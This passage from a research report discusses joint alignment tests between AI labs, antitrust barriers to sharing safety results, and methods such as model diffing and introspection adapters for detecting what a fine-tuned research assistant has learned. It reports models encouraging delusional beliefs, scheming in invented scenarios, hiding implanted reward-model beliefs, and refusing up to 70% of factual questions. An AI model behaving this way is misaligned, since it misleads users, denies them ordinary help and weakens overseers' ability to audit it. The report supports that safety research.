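| Sycophancy | All but o3 struggled, and GPT-4.1 often encouraged delusional beliefs | Both struggled, and Opus 4 often encouraged delusional beliefs |
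| Obeying the developer when a user objects | o3 did well | Both did slightly better than o3 |
| Factual questions without web search | o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up | Both made little up but refused as many as 70% of questions |
| Scheming in 13 invented scenarios | o3 did well and o4-mini did badly | Sonnet 4 did well and Opus 4 did badly when it used reasoning |

Neither lab meant this as a precise ranking, and all the models are now old. Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any of them.

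The tests contained some of each lab's conventions. OpenAI's automated grader gave Claude lower scores than o3 for resisting jailbreaks, but staff who read the answers concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one example, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without admitting it. Opus 4 responded with lawful ways to screen tenants, but the grader, which was better at recognising blunt refusals, marked this as a failure.

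Anthropic had a similar problem when it made OpenAI's models use tools through a text format it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations, and Bowman and colleagues attribute these to their own set-up.

This is fairly direct evidence that a rival's models can expose flaws in a lab's tests. The grader also made mistakes with OpenAI's own models, but less often than with Claude. The exercise didn't test whether one lab's research assistant can find flaws in another lab's research, which is a harder task.

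The labs seem to have learned less about their own models. OpenAI got outside confirmation of what it already knew, that its reasoning models were generally more robust and that misuse and sycophancy needed work. It also saw how its models behaved in situations it hadn't prioritised, such as deciding whether to report wrongdoing. Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results, but gives few details. Its next model, Opus 4.1, did much better on misuse and somewhat better on sycophancy in Anthropic's own tests.

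Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising. It thought publishing test materials would help more labs with less effort.

### Is antitrust mostly an excuse?

Labs have other reasons to withhold information, such as protecting trade secrets and the details of their monitors. Contracts can also hinder cooperation. Shortly after the joint tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The dispute may have been unrelated to safety testing, but a lab that can lose access to a rival's model can't rely on that access for checking its work.

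Some critics think the labs exaggerate their antitrust worries. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, suspects that AI companies want protection from new competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't think they needed an antitrust waiver.

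Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow waiver. The two companies may disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei also wants the industry to slow down. The current talks appear to be about safety cooperation, not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

Legal worries also seem to discourage lawful sharing. Just Security reports that lab employees, speaking off the record, often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns. It also quotes testimony from the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies can share.

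These sources aren't neutral. The labs fund Meserole's organisation, and the Just Security article comes from people who helped shape the Senate bill. But the government found in 2014 that legal advice was making companies reluctant to share information about cyberattacks, so their basic account is believable.

A lab that posts a failed experiment on its website would face little risk under Section 1, because it hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor. Labs still publish few of their failures, probably more because of trade secrets, lack of time and concern for their reputation than because of antitrust law.

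I think antitrust is mostly a weak excuse for not sharing ordinary alignment results. It matters more for information too dangerous to publish, such as a way to evade a monitor, because labs can only share it privately. It matters most for joint delays, where lawyers' caution seems justified.

### What could labs share in practice?

Suppose the lab with the honesty test notices that the test counts unclear answers as honest. It could publish the scoring rule, along with its results under that rule and under one that counts only clear, honest answers. Other labs could then quickly check their own tests for the same problem.

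The lab might not want to publish the 1,000 questions, since future models could train on them. It could share them privately with other labs or through an evaluator such as METR. Including results only for released models would be safer, because a score for an unreleased one could reveal how close it is to launch. Each lab should then decide separately whether to change its test. The main obstacle would probably be embarrassment, since the lab would have to admit that its published scores were too high.

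Reporting a failed alignment method is more commercially sensitive. Other labs would need to know what the lab tried, on what size of model, how many times, and how big the effect was, and some of this could reveal how the lab trains its products. The lab could repeat the experiment on an open model and publish that version, or send other labs a private note that leaves out the details of its training system.

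The note should include the results, not just the conclusion. If four labs' assistants all learn from a note that says "this method doesn't work", one lab's mistake could lead all of them to reject a good idea. The labs also shouldn't agree to abandon the method, because that could illegally restrict research and would stop anyone from finding out that the first experiment was wrong. If they want to run follow-up experiments together, they could sign a research agreement and notify the agencies.

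A model trained on private files is the hardest of the three to share, because it can memorise and repeat parts of its training data, which might include launch dates, costs and employees' private messages. A confidentiality agreement could protect the lab's trade secrets, but it wouldn't make exchanging launch dates between competitors lawful.

The labs could exchange research problems instead of models. Lab B might write 50 problems, some with a hidden flaw, such as an honesty test that miscounts unclear answers. Lab A would add its own project names and background documents to make the prompts look internal, then run its assistant on them. A clean team would check the answers and send Lab B only a list of the flaws the assistant found. Lab B would then do the same with problems from Lab A.

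If the labs don't trust each other to report the results honestly, an outside evaluator could run both assistants. Four companies have already given METR access to their internal models, so this is plausible. The evaluator could tell each lab privately which flaws its own assistant missed and publish only the number of flaws both missed.

The labs would also need to agree in advance that neither will train on the other's problems. Otherwise the next versions of both assistants might recognise these particular flaws without being any better at finding new ones.

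## How could a lab detect and reduce the narrowing?

A lab would learn which flaws its assistant misses by swapping research problems with a rival. But the model might have missed the same flaws before it trained on the private files, so the lab also needs to compare the assistant with the model it was built from to find out whether the files caused the problem.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for safety research. Researchers have tested tools that could help, but mostly on small models with one implanted habit.

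### A before-and-after test

The lab would give the same alignment problems to its assistant and to several other models.

| Model to compare with the assistant | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The untuned model, from before the private training | The total effect of the private training |
| A copy with the same amount of extra training on public text | Whether any extra training would have done the same |
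| The untuned model with the lab's files to read | Whether reading the files has the same effect as training on them |
| Other developers' models | Which blind spots the whole field shares |

If a lab adds its private data during mid-training, the checkpoint from just before that point is not a finished model. To make a comparison, the lab would have to train two copies from that checkpoint, one with the private data and one with public data in its place, and then give both the same later training.

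Each model would answer every problem several times, with a neutral prompt and with one that looks like it came from inside the lab. Judges who don't know which model wrote an answer would then score the range of ideas, the flaws each model found, and how much it deferred to the lab's usual methods.

To measure the range of ideas, the judges could sort an equal number of proposals from each model into families and calculate the Shannon entropy for each model. Suppose the untuned model spreads its proposals evenly over eight families, for an entropy of 3 bits. If the assistant puts half of its proposals in one family and spreads the rest evenly over five others, its entropy is 2.16 bits, the same as an even spread over about 4.5 families.

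The lab could plant flaws in made-up studies. Song (2026) used a similar method in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planting five errors in each of 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Half of the lab's flaws should depend on one of the lab's own assumptions, such as counting unclear answers as honest, and half should be unrelated to its habits, such as testing a model on its own training data. Some studies should be sound, because otherwise a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

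To test for deference, a lab could have the model choose a method and plan an experiment for each problem. The lab's usual method should be a poor choice in half of the problems and a good one in the rest, since always avoiding it would be as unthinking as always using it.

The judges should score what a model does as well as what it says. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, then asked them about the facts directly and had them play a game that depended on the same facts. The models gave the false answer to at least 95.8% of the direct questions, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, the false documents pushed its choices in the game towards the false answer.

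An AI judge can favor its own answers even when the models' names are hidden. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), AI models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself. The judges therefore shouldn't include the assistant or its close relatives, and some should be people from outside the lab.

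### What would count as narrowing?

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The assistant misses more flaws that depend on house assumptions, but finds the others as often as before | It has picked up the lab's blind spots |
| It misses more flaws of both kinds | It has lost some general ability |
| It proposes fewer kinds of idea, and the ones it drops fail when someone tries them | It has learned something useful |
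| It proposes fewer kinds of idea, and the ones it drops work as well as those it keeps | It has narrowed for no good reason |
| The untuned model changes in the same way once it can read the files | Reading the files is enough to cause the change |

Suppose both versions find 60% of the unrelated flaws, but the private training lowers the rate for house assumptions from 60% to 45%. A general loss of ability can't easily explain that 15-point gap. With 100 flaws of each kind, though, the margin of error would be about 19 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400 of each, the margin would be about 10 points.

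Memory could also hide the narrowing if staff base the planted studies on real incidents, because the assistant may recognise them from the files and find the flaws without independent judgement. Comparisons with another developer's model have a different problem, because that model may find more flaws simply by being a better reviewer.

Testing the ideas that the assistant dropped takes more work than any other step, because somebody has to run the experiments. On fuzzy questions, the results may still not settle whether the assistant was right to drop an idea.

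### Comparing the model before and after

The test detects narrowing only in the areas researchers think to test. Model diffing, which compares a model's internal activity or raw predictions before and after training, could help them choose those areas.

Minder and colleagues ran random web text through both versions of a model, averaged the difference in their activity over the first five tokens, and translated that difference into words. An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

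These traces mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary public text. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general subject. Replaying public data, as Google did to protect its model's general skills, would therefore make it harder to see what the private data had changed. Broad training, such as teaching a model to chat, also left few traces or none.

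Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success by comparing only the models' predictions. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each token *v* that could follow a text *x*, the method calculates:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit after training − logit before training

With the suggested settings, it does this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across the lists.

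This method beat Minder and colleagues' method even when the training data contained twice as much public text as text on the subject. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a model with 52 implanted beliefs about what earns a high score from reward models (models that score answers during training). Other researchers had trained this model to hide the beliefs, but the method still found tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, it found "chocolate", which relates to a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate.

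The choice of text mattered. Spanish text helped to reveal a belief that applied only to answers in Spanish, so a lab should probably use text that resembles its own documents. However, a list of tokens shows only which topics a model learned about. If "interpretability" appeared in the list, the lab wouldn't know whether the assistant had become more or less optimistic about it.

Other methods learn a set of internal features for both versions of the model and look for features that changed. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, used one to isolate the features behind trained behaviours in ten small test models, and then to reduce those behaviours. But these methods can also show differences that come from the tool rather than the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy example in which a difference appeared or disappeared depending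 on how the tool was set up.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control that helps show whether a new feature came from the fine-tuning. Researchers adapt the tool in stages, first to the old model reading the new data, then to the new model reading the old data, and finally to the new model reading the new data. Only features that first appear in the final stage are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

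It's hard to tell which method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers test the methods on different tasks and score them in different ways.

### Training the model to report what it learned

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe habits it picked up in training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one in *Introspection Adapters*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave each of nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, then trained a single adapter across the copies so that each would describe its own habit. Researchers can attach the same adapter to a new copy whose habits they don't know.

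AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool. A model with the same 52 beliefs about reward models disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it.

However, the model never mentioned the goal that connected those beliefs, which was to get high scores from reward models. A research prior is probably more like that goal than like a single habit. An adapter might reveal that an assistant prefers a certain benchmark without revealing the assumption behind the preference.

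The adapter also produces many false alarms, often reporting habits from its own training that the model doesn't have. Building it takes a lot of resources, though reusing it takes few. It's also worse at finding habits that were already in the model when the adapter's training began. Models described two such habits in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the habits were added later. A lab should therefore build the adapter on the untuned model rather than on its customised assistant.

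Side effects of fine-tuning seem harder for a model to report than habits that researchers implant on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had posted online, many of them for unrelated purposes. They measured how each model's safety had changed in areas such as fraud, then trained adapters to report the changes.

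On new models and new areas, their own adapter was right 56% of the time about whether a Qwen model had become safer, riskier or neither, compared with 48% for always giving the most common answer. For Gemma models the figures were 52% and 51%, so the adapter added almost nothing. Simple probes did about as well as the adapter in several of the tests.

A change in research judgement would usually be a side effect too, so these weaker results are probably the better guide. Nobody seems to have tried model diffing or introspection adapters on research judgement.

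### Which remedies have researchers tested?

| Remedy | Where it acts | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or exclude AI-written documents | The assistant's writing going back into the files | Tested against model collapse in two small models | Losing much of the lab's recent work |
| Keep failed results and dissent | What the assistant learns from the files | Proposed, with some related experiments | Staff time, and old failures may put the assistant off good ideas |
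| Keep an untuned model as a second reader | Review of the assistant's work | Proposed, with related tests of AI reviewers | Running a model that doesn't know the lab's systems |
| Assign different research directions | Which experiments the assistant tries | Tested on teams of agents, with mixed results | Very little |
| Ask another developer's model or outside researchers | Review of the assistant's work | Tested on planted errors and in a few real reviews | Time and confidentiality |

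Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector to estimate whether AI had written a text, then trained the next model on fewer of the texts that were probably AI-written. This prevented collapse in GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved the models when there was enough human writing. *Context Collapse* (2026) also suggests watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-written text. A lab could more easily log who wrote each document, but a person's document may still repeat an agent's arguments.

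Labeling a document as AI-written probably won't help much if the lab still trains on it. When Slocum and colleagues labeled documents as false, the labels barely reduced models' belief in the more plausible claims. A label that only identifies the author as an AI would presumably do even less.

Excluding the documents would break the loop, but it could make the files worse. In the drift model, a mistake would then stay as common as it is in people's own writing, even if assistants would usually have corrected it. Excluding the documents also conflicts with keeping failed results, because agents now run many of the experiments and record the failures. A lab could perhaps keep the agents' code, settings and raw results but leave out their explanations.

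Dissent could get lost when a lab turns developers' edits into training examples, as Kini and colleagues did at Google. If a developer convinced a reviewer that a comment was wrong, there may have been no edit to use, so the argument was probably left out of that part of the data.

A lab could keep these arguments. In the earlier experiment on first-person reactions, mixing in opposing views weakened the attitude a model learned, but nobody has tested this with research disputes. Records of failures should also include the model's size and the number of attempts, as a note to another lab would.

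An untuned version of the model, used as a second reader, could catch mistakes that came from the private files, but not ones that both versions learned from public text. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models and found that checking worked best when the checker came from a different model family. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found a similar result using a second model's internal activity to detect errors.

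A lab might be able to get both readers from one model. Anthropic has studied a way to confine knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules, which developers can switch on or off. If this also worked for knowledge of the lab's files, the lab could switch that knowledge off for reviews.

The easiest remedy is to assign agents different research directions. This worked well in Anthropic's experiment with nine agents, but it probably does less to correct blind spots the agents share.

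The evidence for using another developer's model is modest. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, and two fresh reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model caught 56.7%. But this mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's documents.

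### Would retrieval avoid the problem?

If the assistant only looked files up, mistakes in them would be easier to correct, but the files would still steer it.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had models answer questions from web pages, such as which Twitch streamers are best. They turned the answers into new articles and added these to the pages the models read next. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, a model came to give essentially the same answer every time. A single article could start this, because models cited their own articles more than other articles, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The simulations added no new human writing, which probably exaggerates the effect. Still, a lab that uses retrieval should limit how many of the assistant's own notes appear in its search results.

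A lab also cannot simply remove its assumptions from the files, because they are mixed with information the assistant needs. The design document that wrongly describes the honesty test as validated may also explain how to run it. Google's customised model was useful largely because it had learned the company's rules.

It might be better to let the customised assistant run the experiments and have a reviewer without that training question them. But the reviewer will need some of the lab's documents to understand a study, and reading them may persuade it that the test is fine. The lab could show it the study first, record its objections, and then let it read the documents. In Song's experiment, hiding the original instructions raised the scores of the two weaker outside reviewers by two to three points and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's, though Song didn't check whether these differences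 were statistically significant.
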